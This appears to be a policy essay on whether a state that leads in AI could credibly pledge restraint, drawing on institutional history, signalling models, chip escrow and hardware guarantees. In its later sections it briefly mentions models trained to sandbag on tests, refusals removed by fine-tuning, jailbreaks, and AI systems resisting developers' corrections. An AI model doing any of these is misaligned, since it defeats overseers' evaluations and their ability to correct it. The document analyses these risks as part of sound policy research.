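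Even an institution that usually works by its rules may not restrain the leading state when it matters. Stone's *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* examines the conditions that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) attaches to its loans. In ordinary cases, the Fund's staff had broad authority. But when a borrower was important to the United States and desperate enough to ask for its help, American influence led to fewer conditions. Stone concludes that the Fund has formal rules for everyday business and informal ones that give powerful countries exceptional access. His *IMF Governance and Financial Crises with Systemic Importance* describes how, in crises that threaten the whole financial system, the real decisions are made outside the Fund's formal organization.

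Stone's findings are a reason not to judge an institution by its routine record. An international AI agency might follow its rules in nearly every licensing decision, and the leader might still intervene in the one case on which a weaker state's security depended. However, the interventions Stone found mostly helped America's friends, so they are not evidence that the leader would use informal control to attack a fellow member.

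Ikenberry replies that ignoring other states harms the United States even when they cannot fight back, because they can refuse to help and their leaders may win votes by defying Washington. A growing world economy also increases the number of problems that the United States cannot solve alone. His argument therefore does not require institutions that can stop a determined superpower, and he concedes that the actual restraints on American policy in post-war Europe were "minimal". In *The end of liberal international order?* (2018), he adds that the ideas behind this order are older and broader than American dominance, and will probably survive the order's crises.

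Jervis (2002) agrees with Schweller that institutions are too weak to restrain a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules, but thinks institutions can influence what those leaders want in the first place. Such influence is plausible in an alliance where generations of officers have worked together. It would help less with AI if the leading state's advantage grew faster than its officials' habits changed.

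Ikenberry's comparison of Europe with East Asia suggests that a leading state restrains itself towards the states whose help it needs. In Europe, the United States wanted to integrate West Germany with its neighbours and build a barrier against communism. It could not do this by force, so it agreed to work through NATO and other shared institutions. In East Asia it was more dominant and wanted less, so it made separate deals with individual allies and kept more freedom to act. This contradicts Ikenberry's expectation that a larger gap in power makes binding institutions more likely. A state that leads in AI might offer real influence to countries that make its chips, and much less to a country that only buys its software.

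### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up. A group of American officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had already concluded that inspectors alone could not police a ban. They wanted an international agency to own or run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines onwards, and to spread its plants among several countries. Any government could still seize the plants on its territory, but that would warn the others, who could then seize the plants on theirs.

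The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), added swift punishment for violators and ruled out any veto to protect them. Under his proposal, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full knowledge only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Baruch said a country "must have more than words to reassure it" before giving up a winning weapon.

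Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021) also gives this deadline. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

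| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal of June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| When the United States gives up its bombs | After international control is working | Within three months |
| Who checks compliance | An international agency that owns or runs dangerous plants | Mainly each government |
| Can a permanent member of the Security Council veto punishment? | No | Yes |
| Who takes the larger risk at the start | The Soviet Union | The United States |

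Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to the agency and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the United States then decided the controls were not good enough, or elected a president who opposed the plan, nobody could have made it give up its bombs, and the Soviet Union could not have made its mines and laboratories secret again.

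Dividing the plan into stages would not necessarily have reassured the Soviet Union. If there were four stages and the United States had a 90 percent chance of completing each one, the chance that it would complete all four would be 66 percent. Schelling's advice to divide a large exchange into instalments works when each side gives up something of similar value in each instalment, but in Baruch's plan the American concession that mattered most to the Soviet Union came at the end.

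The Soviet proposal had the opposite flaw. The United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to find out whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. According to the United Nations record of a later General Assembly debate, one delegate objected that the proposed ban had no effective means of enforcement. The United States would not have been helpless, because it would still have had the factories and scientists to build new bombs, but this also meant that destroying the existing ones would have given the Soviet Union only limited reassurance.

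Removing the veto was meant to make punishment certain, but the Soviet Union saw it as letting an American majority decide whom to punish. On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto. The vote gave him a reason to object, because it showed how few supporters the Soviet Union would have in an agency that decided by majority.

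The order of the steps may not have decided the outcome. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Stalin was already building a bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1949, and he might have rejected even a credible offer. The United States also kept making bombs during the talks and tested two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, which did little to make its offer more believable.

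An AI leader that offered to place its most capable systems under international control would face the same difficulty over timing. It would want other countries inspected before it gave anything up, and its rivals would be reluctant to reveal their projects while it kept its lead. It could reduce their risk by making an early concession that it could not easily take back. The Acheson–Lilienthal proposal to spread nuclear plants among several countries might also suit data centres, although a government that seized one would gain far more if it also had the best models to run on it.

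### What NATO did and did not prevent

Between 1944 and 1951 the United States helped create the IMF, the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and several alliances in Asia. Ikenberry regards this as the fullest example of strategic restraint. Later events support his view. NATO survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, although some theorists had expected it to weaken without a common enemy, and America's allies did not combine against the United States.

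Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, examines whether NATO calmed fears of both abandonment and domination. He finds that it helped with abandonment, because a formal alliance of many countries made it harder to imagine the United States leaving Europe than a promise to West Germany alone would have.

He finds little evidence that NATO kept the United States from dominating its allies. During the Berlin crisis of 1958–1962, American officials consulted Britain and France about what to do if the Soviet Union cut off access to the city, but they were prepared to act without them. The United States had also set up its own military command in Europe so that it could act outside NATO's command.

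The Europeans sometimes refused American demands successfully. In late 1950 they resisted a plan to rearm West Germany rapidly, even though the United States threatened to withhold combat troops. In 1954 France rejected a European army that the Eisenhower administration badly wanted. Trachtenberg attributes these successes to America's need for European support against the Soviet Union, not to NATO's rules.

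NATO worked better as a promise that the United States would not abandon its allies than as a promise that it would not dominate them. That record is less encouraging for a weaker state that wants an AI leader to restrain itself. A dependent ally that mainly fears losing access to the leader's AI systems could take more comfort from it.

### The end of gold convertibility

Unlike NATO, the post-war monetary system let weaker states themselves penalize the United States. Other governments kept their currencies at nearly fixed rates against the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange the dollars they held for gold at $35 an ounce. If the United States sent too many dollars abroad, these governments could run down its reserves by demanding gold.

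After the main European currencies became convertible at the end of 1958, foreign governments accumulated more and more dollars. American leaders worried that their gold would run out, so they restricted foreign investment and other spending abroad. The promise therefore constrained American policy for more than a decade, which is better evidence for Ikenberry's argument than anything in NATO's record.

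As other governments' claims on American gold grew, it became harder for them to penalise the United States by exchanging their dollars for gold. There was no longer enough gold for everyone, so a rush to collect it would have brought down the system on which these governments also relied. The United States also pressed them not to ask for gold. France exchanged many of its dollars anyway, but West Germany, which depended on American troops for its defence, agreed in 1967 to keep holding dollars.

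On 15 August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold and put a temporary 10 percent surcharge on many imports. In December the United States and its partners agreed on a new official price of $38 an ounce, though the United States still would not sell gold at that price. Before August, a government with $35 million could claim a million ounces of gold. At the new price its dollars were worth about 921,000 ounces, which it could not collect. Governments that had trusted the promise to exchange dollars for gold, or had felt unable to test it, lost more than those that had already taken their gold.

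The break did the United States less harm than many experts had predicted. Robert Roosa, a former Treasury official, had feared that floating exchange rates would lead to economic warfare like that of the 1930s, but trade grew after governments let the main currencies float in 1973. Trachtenberg reports that world exports and imports rose from about 24 percent of world output in 1969 to a peak of 61 percent in 2008. The American figure rose from 10.5 to 20.5 percent during the 1970s. He argues that floating rates helped because governments no longer needed restrictions to protect their reserves, though higher oil prices and cheaper shipping also raised these figures. Some economists blame the loss of the link to gold for part of the inflation of the 1970s, which hurt Americans too.

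George Shultz, who managed the move to floating rates as Treasury secretary, said the aim was to gain some of the "freedom of action" that other countries already had. The United States abandoned the commitment because its government had come to find it too constraining. A device that effectively restrained a state leading in AI would give that state's government the same motive to escape. The weaker states that could impose the penalty would need to be able to do so before their claims became too large to collect.

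### The departures of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organizations, 31 of them UN bodies. The stated reason, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), was that they no longer served American interests. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) ranges from the UN climate convention to the International Cotton Advisory Committee. It also includes the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which governments use to reassure one another by voluntarily reporting their arms transfers.

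A state can leave a UN body simply by no longer attending or paying. According to IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* (2026), Trump told American agencies to withdraw from the UN bodies by ending their participation or funding. The United States could do this without leaving the United Nations, so most of these departures came without the long warning that a treaty's notice period gives other members.

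There is little evidence yet of how much the departures have harmed the United States. It saves the money it contributed but loses influence over the organizations' work. Schmidt's results for treaty withdrawals suggest a modest penalty, but he studied states leaving one treaty at a time, so his results are a poor guide to 66 departures at once.

A dominant state can also disable an institution without leaving it. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and in December 2019 that body lost the ability to hear cases. Since then, a government that loses a trade dispute has often been able to avoid a binding ruling by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear.

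| American commitment | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Membership of NATO | Not on the 2026 list, and protected by a statute against withdrawal by the president alone |
| Membership of the IMF and World Bank | Not on the 2026 list |
| Exchange of dollars for gold | Ended in 1971 |
| Binding appeals in WTO disputes | Blocked since 2019 |
| Membership of the UN climate convention | Withdrawal ordered in 2026 |

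The United States has kept its place in several institutions where it has unusual control. It has a veto in the Security Council and enough votes in the IMF to block the most important decisions. NATO acts only when all its members agree, and its top military commander in Europe has always been an American. These are also among the most valuable institutions to belong to, so control may not be why the United States stayed. Still, it ended or disabled the two commitments in the table that gave other states the most power over its policy, the gold promise and binding trade appeals.

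Ikenberry (2017) himself wrote that Trump had broken with 70 years of American tradition. Ikenberry's theory can still explain why earlier presidents chose restraint, and the United States may yet be worse off for abandoning it. But a weaker state needs to know whether institutions can constrain a leading state whose government no longer believes in them, and since 2017 they have often failed.

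## Costly signals and physical limits on an AI leader

An AI leader that could not reassure others through institutions could try to make its pledge believable in two other ways. It could make a sacrifice that a government with hostile plans would refuse to make, which political scientists call a costly signal, or it could give up the physical means of attacking others. But most research on costly signals concerns threats rather than reassurance, and most of the devices that would impose physical limits do not exist yet.

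### Four kinds of costly signal

A state proves little by saying it is determined to fight or content to hold back, because a bluffing state would say the same. Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways of adding a cost to such statements, sinking costs and tying hands. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) argued that two more were possible, because a state can bear the cost when it sends the signal or later, and the cost may or may not depend on whether it keeps its word.

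| Signal | How the cost works | Example from the study of threats | Equivalent for an AI leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | The state pays now, whatever it does later | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Paying for research on making AI systems obey rules |
| Installment cost | The state pays later, whatever it does | Running the base year after year | Funding foreign inspectors year after year |
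| Tying hands | The state pays later, only if it breaks its word | Issuing a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon | Publicly vowing to respect other states' sovereignty |
| Reducible cost | The state pays now and recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Building bomb shelters, which reduce its losses if it goes to war as threatened | Placing AI chips abroad and forfeiting them if it attacks |

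Governments often mix these signals. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo, and Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Both steps would have made a war less painful for the United States without helping it win. Quek points out that the hospital report reached Khrushchev just before he proposed a settlement, but it arrived with other alarming intelligence, so nobody can say how much it mattered.

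In December 2017 Quek tested the four signals on 1,707 American adults. The participants read that one country had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that its threat carried no cost, a low cost of 2 or a high cost of 10. They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

| Signal | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
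| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

The wording affected the ratings even when the cost was zero, so the fair comparisons are within each row. High costs made the threat more believable than no cost did, although the difference for installment costs could be due to chance. Among low costs, only reducible ones helped. The respondents were ordinary people judging a threat between invented countries. They also found high sunk costs persuasive, and they could be badly misled if they judged a pledge of restraint the same way.

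### A model of signalling restraint

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signalling game to a state that expects to gain a decisive advantage. The players are that state (the leader) and a rival. The leader is either restrained, in which case it would gain nothing by dominating the rival, or aggressive, in which case it would gain a lot. The leader knows which type it is, but the rival can only estimate this.

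The leader moves first and chooses how costly a signal to send. The rival sees the signal and either starts a preventive war, which hurts both sides, or waits. If it waits, the leader gains its advantage and either dominates the rival or leaves it alone. The rival would lose more from domination than from war. If the leader leaves it alone, both sides get a payoff of 0, not counting the cost of the signal.

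Suppose war would cost each side 20 and an aggressive leader would gain 100 from domination. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to prevent the war, since that is what the war would cost it. An aggressive leader would accept up to 120, because preventing the war saves it 20 and lets it go on to gain 100, so it will copy any sunk cost that a restrained leader would accept. If a restrained leader spends 15 on a signal, an aggressive one can spend 15 too, wait, dominate the rival and end up with 85. A larger sunk cost, such as 50, does not help, because a restrained leader would rather fight than spend that much and only an aggressive one would send the signal.

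Sunk costs can support a threat because a state that is ready to fight will usually spend more to prove it than a state that is bluffing. They support a promise of restraint less well, because a state that is lying about its restraint has more to gain from being believed than a sincere one.

The next table shows what an aggressive leader ends up with once it has its advantage.

| Signal | Cost of 30, keeps pledge | Cost of 30, breaks pledge | Cost of 120, keeps pledge | Cost of 120, breaks pledge |
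|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk or installment cost | −30 | 70 | −120 | −20 |
| Tying hands or reducible cost | 0 | 70 | 0 | −20 |

With sunk and installment costs, breaking the pledge always leaves the leader 100 better off than keeping it, because it bears the cost either way. With tied hands or a reducible cost, the difference depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty is 30, an aggressive leader still breaks its pledge and gains 70 instead of 100. Both types of leader would accept that penalty, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it accepted. If the penalty is at least 100, the rival still doesn't know which type it faces, but it doesn't need to, because even an aggressive leader gains nothing by dominating.

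These figures assume that someone will certainly impose the penalty. If there is only an even chance that someone will, the penalty has to be at least 200. The leader's growing power therefore weakens its signal both by raising the gain from domination and by lowering the chance that anyone can impose the penalty.

In this model no signal lets the rival tell the two types apart, because an aggressive leader always does better by pretending to be restrained than by being attacked. Patell and Guest find an exception if they assume that an aggressive leader, but not a restrained one, prefers an early war to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival would later catch up. In the example, an aggressive leader must expect to lose at least 20 by leaving the advantage unused, and the penalty for breaking the pledge must be at least 120. It then prefers immediate war to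 accepting the penalty, so only a restrained leader accepts it, and the rival attacks a leader that does not. Sunk and installment costs fail even on this assumption, because any cost high enough to deter an aggressive leader would also deter a restrained one.

This exception is not very reassuring, because it applies only to a government that would rather fight a major power than leave an advantage unused, and the rival discovers the truth just before the war. A milder fear of being overtaken makes an aggressive leader harder to restrain. If the leader expected to lose 15 by leaving its advantage unused, the penalty would have to be at least 115 instead of 100.

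### Would audiences punish a broken pledge?

The simplest way for a leader to bind itself is a public vow, which relies on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for going back on its word. There is good evidence that voters dislike leaders who make threats and then back down, but the evidence is weaker for leaders who break promises of peace.

In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues asked Americans about a president who promised to stay out of a foreign conflict and then joined it. Respondents disapproved of him more than of a president who had made no such promise. Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 for *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022). Their respondents supported the president who broke his promise to stay out as much as one who had been consistent, but still punished a president who backed out of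 a military commitment.

Foreign audiences may be less forgiving. In a survey experiment published in 2025 and cited by Patell and Guest, the political scientist Makito Takei asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup could count as a breach of an earlier commitment to peace. All respondents read about the same buildup, so the experiment separated the effect of the broken promise from that of aggressive behaviour.

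Learning of the broken promise lowered respondents' average belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share who thought they would believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the average fell only from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share fell by 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Americans thus judged a rival more harshly than an ally. An AI leader's allies might likewise be the most forgiving of its broken promises, although they would often be best placed to penalize them.

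Respondents' loss of trust also had limited consequences. Only three of eight comparisons using other measures showed a clear effect, and respondents were as willing as before to work with either government. Takei's results support the claim that breaking promises of peace damages a state's credibility, but they give little reason to think that this damage would stop a government that had much to gain from breaking its promise.

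A penalty can reassure a rival only if the rival knows about it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who threatened an American base and then did nothing. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower than if he had made no threat. They expected almost the same drop in a dictatorship as in a democracy. If this also holds for assurances, which the experiment did not test, China could bind itself publicly about as well as the United States. Real leaders may pay less attention to a rival's domestic politics than survey respondents do. Historical research that Takei and colleagues cite suggests that Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously in 1962.

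Patell and Guest expect audience costs to shrink for a state with a decisive advantage. Its voters may not want to punish their government for breaking a promise to an adversary if they benefit from the breach. Foreign disapproval would also matter less, because the state would need other countries less. They think some audience costs would remain, because a government might prefer being an admired and prosperous country to ruling others by force, but they doubt that this would be enough on its own.

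Secrecy would reduce the cost further. A US president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about covert operations, but can limit the report to eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances and can sometimes delay it. Patell and Guest warn that Congress might not learn of an operation in time to object. They suggest closing these gaps and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

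The wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by autonomous systems might be over in hours and involve no soldiers. New oversight of AI weapons could also backfire by convincing rivals that the United States was about to build some.

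### Chips held in another country

A leader can make its pledge credible without relying on others' disapproval by handing over something valuable that it would lose if it broke the pledge. Patell and Guest call this an escrow mechanism, after the practice of leaving money with a neutral party until both sides have done what they agreed. If the leader got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest AI chips, which the leader could keep abroad indefinitely and still use over a network. If it attacked another state, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

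Weaker states would have to check that the chips were there and that the host could disable them. They would also have to know how many chips the leader had elsewhere, because a fixed deposit matters less as the leader's total grows. If half the leader's chips are abroad and it doubles its total every year without adding to the deposit, the foreign share falls to one-sixteenth after three years. The leader would therefore have to keep adding chips to the deposit, and if it stopped, others would have some warning that it might be preparing to break its pledge. The leader could also keep copies of its AI models at home, so losing the deposit would slow its systems down without taking them away.

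The leader might also take the chips back by force. If the chips were worth 150 to the leader and it had a 60 percent chance of recovering them, its expected loss would be 60, too little to deter it from a gain of 100. Patell and Guest answer that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the leader would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time.

This assumes that the host would dare to defy a dominant state during a war. A rival might, but the leader would hardly trust a rival to wait for a real breach. The leader would accept a neutral host more readily, but such a host would be easier to bribe or threaten, like the third party who held the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example. Patell and Guest also mention depositing prized historical artefacts, which would not become more abundant as AI made the leader richer. But a government bent on domination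 seems very unlikely to give up its plans to save them.

### Weapons that can only answer an attack

Collateral would punish a first strike but not prevent it. A foreclosure guarantee, by contrast, is a step taken now that makes a later harmful act very difficult or impossible. One proposal is the active shield, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1986. It is a weapon built so that it can fire only under certain conditions, such as after an enemy has attacked.

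States already put locks called permissive action links on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use. These locks restrain individual officers but not the government that controls the codes. An active shield would have to restrain the government as well.

Rivals would need to verify that every shield contained the constraint and that nobody could remove it. They would also need to know that the leader neither had nor was building a large arsenal without such constraints. The weapon would have to recognize an attack correctly. Patell and Guest point out that its owner could feed it false signs of an attack to unlock it, while an enemy could disguise a real attack to keep it locked. In negotiations, each side would favour conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A missile that disabled itself on crossing a particular border might be easier to agree on, because a machine can determine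 its location more easily than it can determine who started a war.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest training AI-controlled drones to refuse offensive missions. They regard this as one of their most speculative ideas. It is unclear whether a strike on missile launchers inside an enemy's territory would count as defence. In wartime, the owner might also replace the drone's AI chip with an unrestricted one.

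A perfect shield might still alarm a nuclear rival, because the leader could strike first with other weapons and use the shield to block the retaliation. The ABM Treaty was meant to prevent this danger. Defensive weapons would reassure a rival only if the leader also limited the weapons it could use to strike first.

### Automatic loss of assets

An automatic penalty would disable some of the leader's own assets if the leader struck first. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres when it receives evidence of an American first strike. The penalty would not depend on angry voters or a brave host country.

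Rivals would have to verify that the leader could not bypass the switch or move its work to other data centres. Both sides would also have to trust the evidence that triggers the switch. Suppose the leader has a 0.5 percent chance of striking first in any year. If a detector recognizes 99 percent of first strikes and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of years without a first strike, about two-thirds of its alarms will be false. An enemy could also forge the evidence to disable the leader's data centres before attacking.

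A human override would reduce the damage from false alarms, but the leader could also use it after a real first strike. Locking the assets for a limited time, instead of destroying them, would make mistakes less disastrous but would also weaken the penalty. The leader might also build new AI systems that the switch did not cover. Patell and Guest suggest letting the discovery of such systems trigger the penalty too. The detector would then have to identify something even harder to recognize, which would create more opportunities for false alarms.

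### Limits built into AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building enforcement into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that could monitor all data entering and leaving the chip. This processor could record the chip's work, sign statements about it that outsiders could check, and block any computation that broke a rule. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

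An owner could commit its chips to a rule for a fixed term and be unable to cancel the commitment before the term ended. Suppose the leader committed its chips for three years at a time and promised to renew six months before each term ended. Failing to renew would give notice of withdrawal, as under a treaty, but the chips would keep enforcing the rule for the remaining six months. When the INF Treaty was ending, by contrast, both governments stopped accepting its limits as soon as the notice period began.

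In a stricter version, all the chips covered by an agreement would follow a common set of rules that only several governments acting together could change. Aarne and Petrie count this among the system's greatest advantages, because no government could suddenly abandon the agreement.

Limits built into chips suit a promise not to develop certain AI systems better than a promise to use them peacefully. Chips could limit how much computing goes into training a model, because each processor can pass on a running count of the work behind its results. But they could not enforce a general rule against harming other countries because, as Petrie and colleagues note, a chip used to search software for flaws cannot detect whether its user intends to repair or exploit them.

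The leader could also place a copy of an advanced model on locked chips inside a weaker state, which could use it privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. The leader could not take the model back, so a dependent ally would be protected from being cut off. This would help less if the leader's newer models were far better, or if the safeguards prevented the copy from assisting with military defence.

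The weaker state would have to trust the design of the chips and the factories that made them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor for a device, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. They also suggest examining a random sample of finished devices. Testing one device in a thousand would give inspectors a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of a thousand compromised devices. Sampling is therefore useful against large-scale cheating, but a thief who wanted to extract one powerful model might need to compromise only one device.

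The leader could also make unrestricted chips in secret or buy large numbers of them. To prevent this, an international body would need to monitor chip factories and track powerful chips after their sale. A state that could make its own chips might still leave an agreement gradually by producing unrestricted ones. According to Aarne and Petrie, no single country had a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips in 2025, so a leader would have needed others' help to leave quickly.

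A more serious danger is that one state finds a flaw that lets it remove the limits on its own chips while everyone else's stay in place. If changing the rules required that state's signature, it could also block the others from removing theirs. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility might make binding rules unacceptable to many important states. A state that leads in AI would probably be the most likely to find such a flaw, because it would have the best systems for finding them.

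Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement that only verifies what states are doing to be more stable than one that also enforces rules, because it leaves each side's chips unrestricted, so either can respond at once if the other cheats. In their simple model of two rivals, a state will keep to an agreement if cheating would give it no more than a 75 percent chance of winning the race. They assume that racing carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and that winning is not much more than 1.5 times as valuable as keeping the present balance.

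This reasoning applies to rivals of roughly equal strength. A leader close to a decisive advantage would put its chance of winning well above 75 percent, and a much weaker state could not respond effectively even if it detected cheating. The weaker state would gain more from binding rules than from verification alone, even with the risk of a hidden flaw.

The technology is not ready for either use. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they expected the strongest protections to take several years. They hoped that American export controls would create early demand, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the main rules they cited, which dated from January 2025.

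### AI systems trained to follow treaties

A leader could also train its AI systems to refuse orders that would break its pledge. Developers already train their systems to follow model specifications, which are documents that describe how a system should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents. They compare this with "treaty-following AI", which Maas and Olasunkanmi proposed in 2025. An AI system trained to follow the UN Charter, for example, would refuse to help plan an invasion that the Charter forbids.

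This proposal matters more as AI systems take over work that officials and soldiers now do. If a legal commitment depends on people who will refuse unlawful orders, a government that replaces those people with AI systems that obey such orders removes one of the few obstacles to breaking the commitment. AI systems that refused them would restore that obstacle.

The AI systems would still have to decide what a treaty forbids, using facts the government might supply. The United States defended its 2025 strikes on Iran partly as helping another country defend itself, and the leading state could describe almost any attack in similar terms. It could also divide an operation into tasks that each looked harmless.

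Training AI systems to refuse is also an unreliable way to bind the leader. Users have repeatedly found ways to make AI systems do what their developers tried to prevent. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove its refusals with further training, and the leader's government could obtain the weights. A weaker state would therefore have to verify both that the leader had trained its systems to refuse and that nobody had altered them since.

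A system that refused to help with an attack could still help invent something that made the attack possible. Patell and Guest point out that a general advance in materials or computing might later lead to a weapon that worked without AI. If the leader barred its systems from any research with possible military uses, it would lose much of what made them valuable.

The leader could also use a restrained system to build an unrestrained successor. To prevent this, each system could refuse to help develop a new one unless the new one had the same restraints and would pass them on. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely hard, because developers cannot yet reliably control how a single system behaves, let alone a long series of them.

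### What inspectors would have to establish

All these limits depend on what outsiders can find out. Patell and Guest, following work by Baker and colleagues, say inspectors would have to show both that the AI systems they knew about were unable or unwilling to help dominate other countries and that the leader had no other powerful systems. In a 2025 report on verification, Harack and colleagues also stress how hard it is to prove that something does not exist.

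Tests can help with known systems. Petrie and colleagues describe a way to run them on secure chips that would hide the model from the testers and the test questions from the model's developer. But a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose, and Petrie and colleagues regard detecting this as a very difficult open problem.

To check for undisclosed systems, inspectors could compare a data centre's recorded work with its total capacity. Suppose it can do 100 units of computing a month and the records account for 92. Over three months, the missing 8 units a month would be enough for a secret project that needs 24. If the records accounted for all 100 units, that data centre could not have trained a secret model, but inspectors would still have to look for data centres that the leader had not declared.

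Aarne and Petrie consider a promise by the AI leader not to develop any technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. A nuclear-armed rival would value this pledge most, but it may also be the hardest to check. Inspectors could watch for known dangers such as advanced missile defence, but detecting unforeseen ones might mean monitoring the leader's entire research system. By the time such a technology appeared, the rival might be too far behind to respond. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect weaker states to seek limits on the AI lead itself while they still have bargaining power, and the leader to prefer a promise about how it will use that lead.

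### Lock-in and the proposers' verdicts

A restraint that nobody can remove can do lasting harm if it enforces a bad rule. Patell and Guest warn that a method for making AI systems pass on respect for sovereignty forever could also make them pass on badly chosen or malicious principles. A system that resisted changes to its restraints might also resist developers' attempts to correct dangerous behavior.

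Chip rules carry a similar risk because the governments that control them could use them for political ends. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring several major states to agree to any change and permanently allowing some small or safe uses. But an error in a permanent permission would be hard to correct, and requiring several states to agree can block necessary repairs as well as abuse. Renewable commitments lasting a few years each would limit the harm from a bad rule, although a dominant leader might wait for them to expire.

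Patell and Guest think a believable promise would be difficult if a rival is very confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. They think such a promise might require both major political effort and technical breakthroughs. They consider it very unlikely at present that the United States would accept escrow, active shields or automatic penalties, and far from obvious that it should.

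Costly signals seem more promising with a rival that doubts it will be dominated. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The combined risk is 12.5 percent. If the rival would lose 100 from domination and 20 from war, its expected loss from waiting is 12.5, so it already has reason to wait, and modest signals may be enough to keep it from changing its mind. The same signals would do little to reassure a rival that put the risk at 80 percent.

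Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several measures, none of which would be enough alone. Three penalties of 40 would add up to more than a gain of 100, if the leader could not escape any of them. But the measures may fail together, because a lead large enough to let a government retake its chips from abroad might also help it forge evidence of an attack and break the locks on its weapons.

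## When a weaker state should rely on an AI leader's pledge

In late 2026 the United States leads in AI and China is its closest rival. Neither has pledged not to use an AI lead against other countries. Their narrower pledges cover human control, communication and the safety of models, and either government could drop most of them without changing a law or giving notice.

### What the United States and China have told each other

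Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a television interview that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Under this narrower version, a person could launch the operation and let machines choose the targets, without taking part in each decision to strike as the first version would require.

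No document shows which version the presidents meant. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements after the talks mentioned the agreement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for both countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. A binding text seems unlikely soon, because Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

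Other countries would gain little protection even if both presidents kept the promise. It might stop a machine from starting a war by mistake, but it would still allow an attack on a weaker state as long as a human gave the order.

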